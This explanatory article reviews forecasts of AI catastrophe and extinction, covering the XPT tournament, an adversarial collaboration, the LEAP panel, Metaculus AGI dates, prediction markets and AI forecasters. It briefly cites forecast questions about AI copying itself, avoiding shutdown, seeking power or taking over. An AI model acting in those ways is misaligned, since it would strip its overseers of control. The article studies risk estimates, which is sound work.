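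The leaders' agreement is weak evidence, because someone who examined the same arguments and found them unconvincing would probably not have been among them. This selection does not make the leaders wrong. They have thought about the question far more than the typical conference author, and a person can join a field because the evidence for its central concern is good.

A shared belief in short timelines does not explain the high risk estimates. Leaders who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was only −0.25. Differences in timelines explain about 6% of the variation in those estimates (0.25 squared), and the rest must come from other disagreements, such as how hard AI will be to control.

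### A 20% chance of catastrophe in five years?

In July 2026 newspapers reported that scientists saw a 20% chance of an AI catastrophe within five years. The figure comes from *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a study by MIT and the University of Queensland. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer, see a summary of the group's answers and can then revise their own. The 272 participants included academics, policymakers, corporate risk specialists and staff of government AI safety institutes.

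The surveyed scientists estimated how severe the harm from 24 kinds of AI risk, from discrimination to cyberattacks, would be between 2025 and 2030 if nobody took extra precautions. For 18 of the 24, their average estimate of the probability of a catastrophic outcome was at least 10%. International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) lists the highest figures as 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and 21% for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm.

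"Catastrophic" here means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or comparable harm to something like democracy or privacy. A single severe hurricane can cause $100 billion in damage, so an outcome can meet this definition and still be far short of extinction. The figures are not P(doom)s or evidence that these experts are more worried than the researchers in AI Impacts' surveys.

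Readers can't combine the figures into an overall risk either, because the categories overlap heavily. One AI-assisted attack on a power grid could count as a dangerous capability, a cyberattack and a result of reckless competition. If the 18 risks were instead independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%.

The participants also estimated the risks assuming that governments and companies take practical, cost-effective precautions. All 24 probabilities stayed above 5%, and five stayed above 10%, including those for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks.

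The International Business Times headline misreported the result as "one in five" scientists thinking AI could develop dangerous capabilities. The result was an average probability of about 20%, not the share of experts who hold a belief. All 272 experts could have given a figure near 20%, or a fifth of them could have been certain of catastrophe while the rest ruled it out.

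## Structured panels of experts and superforecasters

A survey respondent may spend a minute on a question about extinction, and nobody challenges the answer. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded, has smaller groups spend weeks or months on such questions, write down their reasons and argue with people who disagree. It also recruits superforecasters alongside specialists, so readers can compare the estimates of people who know about AI with those of people who have a record of accurate forecasts.

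*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a paper from the institute, defines superforecasters by their results. Most of them finished a year in the top 2% for accuracy in a tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. The rest did very well on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting website. Both mainly posed geopolitical questions that resolved fairly soon.

### The 2022 tournament

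The institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022 with 169 people. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but these numbers are probably swapped, since 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions. The experts covered several risks, including nuclear war and pandemics, and only about 30 specialised in AI. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which uses the tournament's forecasts of biological catastrophe, describes the experts as typically studying these risks at universities, research laboratories or think tanks.

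Participants worked through 59 questions in four stages. They first forecast alone, then worked in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and then in teams that mixed the two groups. In the last stage, they read other teams' forecasts and arguments and could revise their own. The institute gave prizes for written explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. It used reciprocal scoring to reward forecasts for years after 2030, because the outcomes would be known too late to use for scoring.

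In this tournament, a catastrophe killed more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000. These are the final medians for AI:

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
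| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' median probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 is about six times the superforecasters', and for AI-caused extinction it is about eight times. The groups also disagreed about the risk from all causes, though the ratio was smaller for catastrophe. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%.

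Superforecasters thought a catastrophe that killed at least a tenth of humanity was about twice as likely to come from nuclear weapons as from AI (4% against 2.13%). But they thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause human extinction (0.38% against 0.074%). They apparently thought an AI catastrophe was more likely than a nuclear one to end in extinction.

The debate was supposed to bring the two groups closer to agreement, but Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months, despite the incentives to share their best arguments.

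In the teams' written summaries, participants with low forecasts argued that killing everyone would be very hard logistically, because millions of people live in remote places and an AI would have little reason to make the effort to reach them. They also expected people to defend themselves, regulate AI and keep it away from critical systems. Participants with high forecasts listed possible methods, from engineered viruses to attacks on supply chains, and pointed out that an AI might need to succeed only once. They expected people to give AI control of critical systems for efficiency.

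The groups also disagreed about timing. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that superforecasters gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, with AGI defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or an equally profound transformation. These late timelines lowered their risk forecasts. In a follow-up survey in which participants forecast the chance of extinction by 2100 assuming AGI arrives by 2070, respondents' median rose from 0.225% to 1% for superforecasters and from 2% to 6% for experts.

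The experts' figure was nine times the superforecasters' without the assumption and six times with it. Late timelines explain some of the disagreement, but most of it is about how dangerous AGI would be once it existed.

Superforecasters and experts still both gave AI the largest share when asked how to divide an extra $10,000 or 100 new researchers among the risks. The one exception was that superforecasters, in the final survey, put nuclear risk first when dividing $50 billion in a world with no existing spending. Hadshar suggests that they considered AI neglected rather than the greatest danger.

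### Reciprocal scoring

Forecasters normally earn a good score by being right, but they would not live to see the answer to a question such as how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose a substitute. They divide forecasters with good records into two independent teams and pay each person according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median. The prize shrinks as the square of the difference grows. If the other team's median is 5%, a forecast of 10% is off by five points and counts as 25 times as bad as a forecast of 4%, which is off by one.

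This should reward research if the other team is doing research too. A forecaster who expects the other team to be careful can best predict its answer by looking for the truth. But people could also settle on a lazy answer. In Karger and colleagues' example, Anna, Bob and Charlie win a prize only if all three give the same number of pandemic deaths. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each answer is stable because anyone who departs from it loses the prize.

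The solution is to include someone who always makes a serious effort. If Bob and Charlie know that one of the three will do so, and they expect serious effort to lead everyone to the same number, their only chance of winning is to do the modelling too. That expectation is doubtful for AI risk, where people still disagreed widely after months of serious effort.

Private information causes another problem. A forecaster who finds an obscure but important article has an incentive to ignore it if the other team will not have seen it. Karger and colleagues answer that large teams rarely miss anything. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This answer works for facts that people can look up, but not for shared mistakes, because a forecaster who spots a mistake and expects the others to keep making it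 would lose money by correcting it.

Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on questions whose answers they could check. They randomly assigned forecasters to reciprocal scoring, ordinary scoring or no reward for accuracy. The first two groups were about equally accurate, and both did better than the third. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), an independent review, adds that people under reciprocal scoring spent as much time and consulted as many sources as people under ordinary scoring, and that they were predicting a separate team of superforecasters rather than a team like their own. The experiment therefore shows that trying to guess what very good forecasters think can make people more accurate, but it can't show that very good forecasters are right about events a lifetime away.

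The XPT used a variant of reciprocal scoring in which people gave their own forecast and then separately predicted what the experts and superforecasters would say. Only the predictions about other people counted towards the reciprocal score, so nobody had to misstate their own view to win.

People who were better at predicting others' forecasts, as measured by the reciprocal score, tended to give lower risks. Among the top fifth of AI experts on this score, the median forecasts were 3% for AI catastrophe by 2100 and 0.24% for extinction, compared with 12% and 3% for all AI experts. If skill at predicting people goes with skill at predicting AI, this is a reason to favour the lower numbers, but the top fifth was only five people. Superforecasters also scored higher than the experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, not because they were better at predicting experts.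 They are a small community whose members have often discussed forecasts with each other.

Karger and colleagues, who organised the tournament, offer a psychological explanation for the failure to agree. They found that people who were very worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long range but not for the short range, and overestimated how worried others were. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when no result is likely to embarrass them soon. This may be true, but the same pattern of forecasts would appear if worried people believed that the danger comes from systems nobody has built yet. People who overestimate how worried others are can also still be right about AI.

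### The adversarial collaboration

In *The Extinction Tournament*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander suggested that many participants were new to the subject, and that a couple of months discussing it alongside a dozen other questions was too little time for anyone to absorb the arguments. The institute tested this idea in April and May 2023 with a smaller group and a single topic.

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 "sceptics" (nine superforecasters and two specialists) and 11 "concerned" specialists. Staff of Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and others in effective altruism recommended the concerned group. The 22 spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and talking online and by video. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

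They forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The definition covered extinction and "unrecoverable collapse", in which the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. It excluded a future in which people live comfortably under the permanent control of AI.

The sceptics' median moved from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. The debate caused little of even this small change. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three attributed the change to the attention AI risk had begun to get from policymakers and the public after GPT-4. Both groups could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the remaining gap well.

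#### What 2030 could settle

The participants then looked for cruxes, questions that would resolve by 2030 and change someone's forecast for 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The researchers paired each sceptic with each concerned participant. For the median pair, they expected the answer to shrink the gap between the two forecasts from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48, or by about 5%.

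Arithmetic explains much of this apparent stubbornness. Suppose both sides give a question a 20% chance of a "yes". A concerned forecaster at 25% would go to 40% after a yes and 21.25% after a no, and a sceptic at 0.1% would go to 0.3% or 0.05%. The gap would be 39.7 points after a yes and 21.2 after a no. Its average is 0.2 × 39.7 + 0.8 × 21.2 = 24.9 points, the same as today. The average has to stay the same because anyone who expected the answer to raise their forecast on average should have raised it already. Unless the two forecasts would cross over, a question can narrow the expected gap only if the sides disagree about how likely a yes is.

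The small average can also hide large changes of mind. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a concerned participant at 25% who sees a 20% chance of some reassuring event. The participant's forecast would fall to 6.2% if the event happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. At least half of each group had a question that was about as informative as this or more so, but the questions mostly differed between the groups. Concerned participants cared most about progress in alignment research, while sceptics looked for evidence of lethal technologies or of an AI actually seeking power. Near-term economic effects, though often discussed, would have changed few minds in either group.

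#### What explained the gap

Both groups thought powerful AI would probably arrive by 2100. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would beat people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by then, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The groups disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group's median estimate for when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

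The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, to at least one of several severe outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the population to misaligned AI, or very low human well-being because of AI. The longer period only partly explains the agreement, because this list is also broader than the original definition of existential catastrophe. Still, a sceptic could put P(doom) at 0.12% for this century and see a substantial risk of a severe outcome over the next thousand years.

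The two groups' disagreement rested on different starting points. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and doubted that long theoretical arguments are much use for forecasting. Concerned participants started from the observation that many other species died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived.

Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* argued about the second difference. One suggested that concerned people need long arguments because they are predicting a break with history, whereas sceptics can simply point to the past. Another replied that this does not make long arguments any more reliable, and that failing to persuade people with good forecasting records is a strong warning sign. A third said that the concerned group thought the sceptics were the ones relying on a long chain, because many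 things have to go right for humanity to survive and some of them seem unlikely.

The study can't show which starting point is better. The institute chose its 22 participants because they disagreed, and the concerned ones came from a single intellectual circle, so the results are weak evidence of how common either view is. But the sceptics did not think a low probability made the risk acceptable. Comparing a 1% and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying, one wrote that "both forecasts easily cross the threshold of being 'too damn high'".

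### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The XPT closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and its forecasts have not changed since. The Forecasting Research Institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), began in June 2025 and is due to run for three years, with new questions roughly every month. The institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* describes a panel of more than 330 computer scientists, economists, AI industry staff and policy specialists, along with 60 superforecasters. About 1,400 members of the US public also answer the questions, and the institute weights their replies to match the national population.

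Panellists give probabilities or quantities and write down their reasons, but they do not debate in teams over several rounds, as in the tournament. The institute writes most questions so that it can check the answers later and track who was accurate. This gives panellists a reason to be careful, though a much weaker one when the forecast is about 2100.

Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, covered major risks. As in the XPT, a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity (over 800 million people today) within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports the experts' median forecasts for a catastrophe caused by AI as 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. Their medians for a catastrophe from any cause were 4.2% by 2050 and 10% by 2100.

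Panellists also forecast under fixed assumptions about progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports these expert medians:

| AI-caused catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
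| No assumption about progress | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Slow progress to 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress to 2030 | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The risk is five times as high with rapid progress as with slow progress for the two later dates, and about 12 times as high for 2030. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to meet the definition, and some expected smaller accidents to lead to protective rules first. The median expert attributed about 30% of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is slow and 67% if it is rapid.

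The institute asked all three groups about a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters thought this most likely, with a median forecast of 70%, compared with 62% for experts and 35% for the public. Experts and superforecasters who expected such an event gave even odds that it would come by 2035, and most often imagined cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure.

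Superforecasters also no longer expect slower progress than experts on every question. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from the previous wave, panellists forecast when AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037.

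The panel's medians don't show how widely its members disagree. In an earlier wave, a quarter of the experts put the chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 at 81% or higher, and another quarter put it at 30% or lower.

#### The question about what panellists will say

One LEAP result needed a correction. The institute's first report, in November 2025, stated that the average expert gave a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. Yarrow Bouchard's post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) quoted the question panellists had actually answered, which asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best match at the end of 2030. The blogger titotal then explained why the difference matters.

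The question asks for a share of people, not a probability. A panellist might think rapid progress is 23% likely, and expect 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it by mistake if it does not. Her best estimate of the share would then be 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. Reporting that as her probability of rapid progress would overstate it by more than half. An answer of 23% could also come from someone who is certain that progress will not be rapid but expects 23% of colleagues to choose "rapid" by mistake.

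The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. The institute scores this question by squared error, which favours the average of 36%. If it used the absolute difference between forecast and result, the same panellist should answer 20%, the share in the more likely case. Few people would work this out in the middle of a long survey, and titotal suspected that many had given their probability of rapid progress instead. One superforecaster on the panel admitted doing this, so the 23% combines answers to at least two different questions.

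The institute accepted the point and now writes in the report that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panellists will choose the rapid scenario. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, defended the design. He argued that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, so a direct question would have no answer to score, whereas anyone can count the panel's votes. That is a fair reason to ask about votes, and titotal proposed asking for the plain probability as well.

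Bouchard also objected that the scenarios start too high. Even in the "slow" one, household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes by 2030. Panellists who expected less progress than this had no lower option to choose, and seeing three ambitious scenarios may have raised their expectations.

The correction does not affect the catastrophe forecasts, because wave 9 asked directly for the probability of a catastrophe. Bouchard's objection applies to the figures for slow progress, since that scenario also assumes a capable AI assistant by 2030. A forecaster who expects AI to stall might give a figure below 2%.

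### Why safety specialists give higher figures

The AI safety leaders surveyed in February 2026 had a median estimate of 25%, five times the LEAP experts' 5%, but the ratio means little by itself because the two groups answered different questions. The leaders' question covered extinction and permanent disempowerment from any cause. If AI took lasting control of the world and left everyone alive, that would count under the leaders' question but not under LEAP's. An epidemic that AI helped someone start could count only under LEAP's question if it killed a billion people and civilisation recovered. Using LEAP's 10% for catastrophes of every cause would cut the ratio to 2.5, but that figure includes many disasters that humanity would survive.

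Comparisons within a single study are less confounded. The first three rows below show different people's answers to the same question, and the last three show the same people's answers to different questions.

| Study | Lower median | Higher median | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT, AI catastrophe by 2100 | Superforecasters, 2.13% | AI experts, 12% | 6 |
| XPT, AI extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters, 0.38% | AI experts, 3% | 8 |
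| Collaboration, existential catastrophe by 2100 | Sceptics, 0.12% | Concerned, 20% | 167 |
| XPT, AI experts | Extinction by 2100, 3% | Catastrophe by 2100, 12% | 4 |
| LEAP, experts, AI catastrophe by 2100 | Slow progress, 2% | Rapid progress, 10% | 5 |
| Collaboration, sceptics | Existential catastrophe by 2100, 0.12% | Severe harm within 1,000 years, 30% | 250 |

The two extreme ratios come from a study that chose participants because they disagreed and from a question that changed both the outcome and the deadline. The other four are all between 4 and 8, so changing either the people or the question could produce a gap as large as the one between LEAP and the safety leaders.

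Who is asked probably matters more for that gap. The concerned group in the collaboration still gave 20% under a definition that left out disempowerment and required extinction or a collapse lasting a million years, so counting disempowerment is probably not the main reason safety specialists give high figures. Short timelines don't fully explain the gap either. LEAP's experts gave only 10% even when they assumed that AI would match the best humans at everything by 2030, which is earlier than the safety leaders expected.

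"Expert" also means different people in different studies. In 2022, the XPT's AI experts gave a 12% chance of a catastrophe by 2100. In 2026, after four years of very fast progress in AI, LEAP's experts gave nearly the same event a 5% chance. The most likely reason is that the XPT recruited people who studied existential risks, while LEAP includes many economists, computer scientists and policy specialists who don't. Changes in opinion and LEAP's lack of team debate could also have contributed.

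Forecasters with strong records can still give high estimates. Samotsvety, a group of forecasters who have done well in competitions, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%. The XPT superforecasters' 2.13% was for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, which a takeover need not do, but that difference is unlikely to explain the whole gap. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) conclude more generally that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often come to very different views of timelines and risk.

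The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Their accuracy on those questions therefore gives no clear reason to choose one group over the other.

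## Prediction platforms, markets and forecasts made by AI

The Forecasting Research Institute chooses its panellists and questions them on set dates, whereas prediction platforms let anyone forecast at any time. AI systems can now answer hundreds of questions a week. Platforms and AI systems produce more current figures than surveys do, but extinction is much harder for them to forecast than an election, partly because nobody can collect a reward for predicting it correctly.

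### Metaculus' dates for AGI

A Metaculus user answers a "when" question with a curve that spreads probability over possible dates. The site keeps each person's latest curve, gives more weight to recent ones and averages them. The headline date is the median of the combined curve. Forecasters compete for points and reputation instead of money. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* argues that pooling offsets individual biases and consistently does better than one person's predictions. But pooling can't remove a bias that most users share, and people who forecast AGI in their spare time may have several biases in common.

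On 26 July 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus was 3 September 2027 for the first weakly general AI system and 8 November 2030 for the first general one, which has to pass much harder tests. For the weakly general system, the middle half of the probability ran from September 2026 to November 2029. These forecasts predate the release of GPT-6 Astra and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

The table shows how the medians have moved. The readings from December 2024 and February 2025 come from Metaculus' question pages, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) and *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). The Decoder reported the 2022 and 2023 dates, and Lifeboat's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* (2023) gives the change since 2020. Longterm Wiki preserved the readings from early 2026.

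| Date read | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | About 2051 | Question not yet open |
| Mid-2022 | October 2042 | – |
| July 2023 | January 2026 | – |
| December 2024 | December 2026 | January 2032 |
| February 2025 | 2026 | April 2030 |
| February 2026 | – | April 2033 |
| March 2026 | – | September 2032 |
| July 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The forecast date for weakly general AI moved nearly 17 years earlier in the year that included the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4. It then slipped by 20 months over the next three years, although AI kept improving. Consistent forecasters should produce some slippage. If a median date passes without the event and a forecaster learns nothing else, the new median should be the old 75th percentile, because only the later half of the distribution is left. In December 2024 the median was December 2026 and the 75th percentile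 was October 2029, so two years without the event or other new information could have added almost three years to the forecast. Some users may also have concluded from the question's strict rule about training data that no system will ever formally qualify.

The median forecast date for general AI moved three years later between February 2025 and February 2026, then more than two years earlier in the next five months. These changes are small compared with the forecasters' own uncertainty. In February 2025, the middle 50% of the forecast probability ran from October 2026 to April 2038. A newspaper that reports a two-year move in the median as a change in expert opinion overstates its significance.

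### From a price to a probability

On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, for example, $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, notes that people commonly read a price of *p* dollars as a probability of *p*. This is because a trader who thinks the event is 80% likely values the contract at 80 cents, and so expects an average profit of 10 cents from buying it at 70 cents. Traders who think the event is less than 70% likely will want to sell at that price. Their trades move the price until buying and selling balance, so the price depends on how much money traders on each side have as well as on what they believe.

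A long wait for the payout distorts a contract's price. If savings earn 4% a year, a dollar due in 24 years is worth 39 cents today. A contract that pays a dollar if AGI arrives by 2050 could therefore trade at 39 cents even if every trader were certain that AGI would arrive by then, unless the exchange paid interest on the stake.

### Why nobody can collect on extinction

Suppose a contract pays $1 if AI kills everyone by 2050. Buyers would be dead if it paid out, so it is worth nothing to them whether they think doom is 1% or 90% likely. Sellers would keep the buyers' money in every future where they could use it. People should therefore be willing to sell at almost any price and nobody should want to buy, so the price would stay close to zero whatever traders believed. It might settle at a few cents, because a seller who locks up 96 cents for a year to earn four does no better than a savings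 account, but that price would not reflect traders' beliefs about AI risk.

Paying the pessimist in advance avoids part of the problem. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky promised to return $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 2030. Whether the bet favours Yudkowsky depends on interest rates as well as on P(doom). If he could earn 2% a year above inflation, the $100 would grow to $129, and he would expect to profit if his P(doom) for 2030 was above about 35%. At 6% it would grow to $213, and he would profit even if he had to repay Caplan. The lender also has to trust that the borrower, who expects the world to end, will have saved enough to repay him.

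### Smaller disasters and conditional questions

Markets can price disasters that leave people alive to be paid. Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* counts 2,821 contracts on some kind of risk on Kalshi and Polymarket, the two largest exchanges. These contracts have attracted $3.8 billion in trades, though the median is only $82,000. Traders could bet on whether AI will cause a million deaths by 2050, but deriving a P(doom) from the price would require an assumption about how fast the probability falls as the death toll rises. Suppose the price implies a 2% chance. If each tenfold increase in deaths halves the probability, the chance of eight billion deaths is about 0.13%. If it divides the probability by ten, the chance is about 0.00025%. The price wouldn't show which assumption is right, and a sudden AI takeover might not follow either pattern.

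The price of a bet on a smaller disaster can also be lower than the chance of extinction. Suppose there is a 3% chance of an AI disaster that kills at least a million people but not everyone, a 10% chance of extinction and an 87% chance of neither. The chance of at least a million deaths is 13%. But traders care only about the futures in which they can spend their winnings, which make up 90% of the total, so they would pay 3/90 of a dollar, or about 3.3 cents, for a contract that pays $1 if at least a million people die. The same effect could distort markets on AGI dates, because someone who expects AGI to be quickly fatal, or to make money worthless, gains little by betting on its early arrival.

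Markets also vary widely in accuracy. Crosier (2026), in *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow’s High Temperature*, examined five years of Kalshi contracts for seven American cities. After the first hour of trading, the market's typical error was about 10% smaller than that of the best public forecast. But Dudley and Magdaleno (2026), in *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting*, found that markets did worse than simple baselines, and note that traders are self-selected and usually have no training in epidemiology. Traders betting on AI disasters would lack the daily feedback that temperature traders get, and most would also lack expertise. Ahart (2026), in *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science*, quotes an interviewee, Borghesi, who warns that a price may reflect only "short-term sentiment or the way a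 contract happens to be written".

Conditional questions are another substitute. Longterm Wiki preserves a Metaculus question about the size of the human population five years after AGI. The median estimate was 8.79 billion, but only 41 people had answered, and that median is compatible with a 40% chance that nobody is left. The question's scale ran from 5 to 15 billion, so extinction and the death of half of humanity would both fall below it. Metaculus also can't award anyone points for correctly predicting extinction.

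A conditional bet on a market is refunded if its condition never comes true, and Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, gives this inconvenience as one reason exchanges offer few of them. He also describes a deeper problem: a conditional forecast need not measure cause and effect. For example, suppose governments will halt AI development if, and only if, there is a frightening accident. After an accident, the risk of catastrophe would be 16% without a halt and 8% with one. If there is no accident, the risk is 4%. An accurate market would show 8% given a halt and 4% given no halt. A minister might conclude that a halt doubles the risk, when a halt after an accident would halve it.

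Forecasters can still use conditional questions to identify useful early signs of catastrophe. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked experts on AI risk to build simplified networks of questions in which the answer to one changes the probability of the next. The probability of the catastrophe itself remains a judgement.

### A million resolved questions

Dickerson, Shinitzky and colleagues published the largest test of these platforms in the journal PNAS in 2026, having first released it as *The knowability of the future*. They analysed 1,014,122 resolved forecasts from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold (which uses play money) and Metaculus, covering ten years, 12 subject areas and horizons from hours to years. Events given a probability of *p*% happened about *p*% of the time. According to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026),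 this was already true a quarter of the way through a contract's life. Later forecasts were more accurate mainly because participants had become better at separating events that would happen from those that wouldn't.

The averages hide consistent errors in some areas. The platforms' probabilities were too high for events involving military conflict, international relations and technology, and too low for events connected with elections.

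Tabarrok (2026), in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, wrote of the overall result that you "can't beat that". Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, replied that calibration is a poor standard by itself. A forecaster who gives every sports team a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated and tells nobody anything. Decker prefers the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, which statisticians can split into three parts:

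Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones, and uncertainty depends only on how often the events happen. Suppose 50 of 100 events occur. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0 − 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. A second forecaster answers 90% for 50 of the events, of which 80% happen, and 10% for the other 50, of which 20% happen. She scores 0.01 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.17. Lower scores are better, so she is the more useful forecaster even though she is worse calibrated.

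The bias on technology is the most relevant finding for AI timelines. If it applied to AGI, the Metaculus dates would be too early. But "technology" covers many subjects, and Todd found that forecasters had mostly underestimated recent AI progress. The study is less helpful for P(doom) because its forecasts resolved within hours or years, and none of the outcomes was extinction.

### AI forecasters and ForecastBench

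An AI forecaster is usually a general model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, with added software that leads it through a long research process. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, asked one made by the company FutureSearch whether the rate of common colds would halve by 2040. It gave a 7% chance and cited 212 sources, taking five minutes and costing $8. A rival system from Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. The agreement is encouraging, but all three forecasts could be wrong, and the outcome won't be known until 2040.

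ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with people on questions that resolve. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) gives scores of 68.9 for the typical superforecaster, 68.8 for the best specialised AI systems, 62.8 for ordinary people and just over 61 for general models without special tuning. A perfect forecaster would score 100, and someone who always answers 50% would score 50. These values fit the formula 100 × (1 − √B), where B is the Brier score. The institute announced in July 2026 that AI had probably reached parity with superforecasters. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) explains that parity here meant the difference was too small to detect statistically.

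Harford's main caution is that the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024, while the AI systems are answering different ones now. ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty, but its developers acknowledge that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time. A Metaculus contest avoids this problem by giving both sides the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a margin that could easily be due to chance. A year earlier the margin was about 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

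Whether AI matches the best human forecasters also depends on the questions. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report from Bridgewater AIA Labs, describes a system that equalled superforecasters on ForecastBench but did worse than market prices on a harder set of questions from heavily traded markets. Combining the system's forecasts with the market prices was more accurate than using the prices alone, so the forecasts contained information that the prices lacked.

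### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

On 11 September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard of catastrophe forecasts made entirely by AI. It uses the four models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a combined measure of AI ability, with at most one from each model family. The first four were Opus 5, Fable 5.1, GPT-5.5 Pro and GPT-6 Astra. Each model chooses its own web searches, reads what it finds and submits probabilities with a short rationale and a list of its key sources (Forecasting Research Institute, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, 2026). The process runs weekly, and the headline figure is the median of the four answers.

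The launch forecasts were for a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's people:

| Deadline | AI as the immediate cause | Any cause |
|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | 0.04% |
| 2030 | 0.47% | 1.1% |
| 2050 | 6% | 8.5% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 19% |

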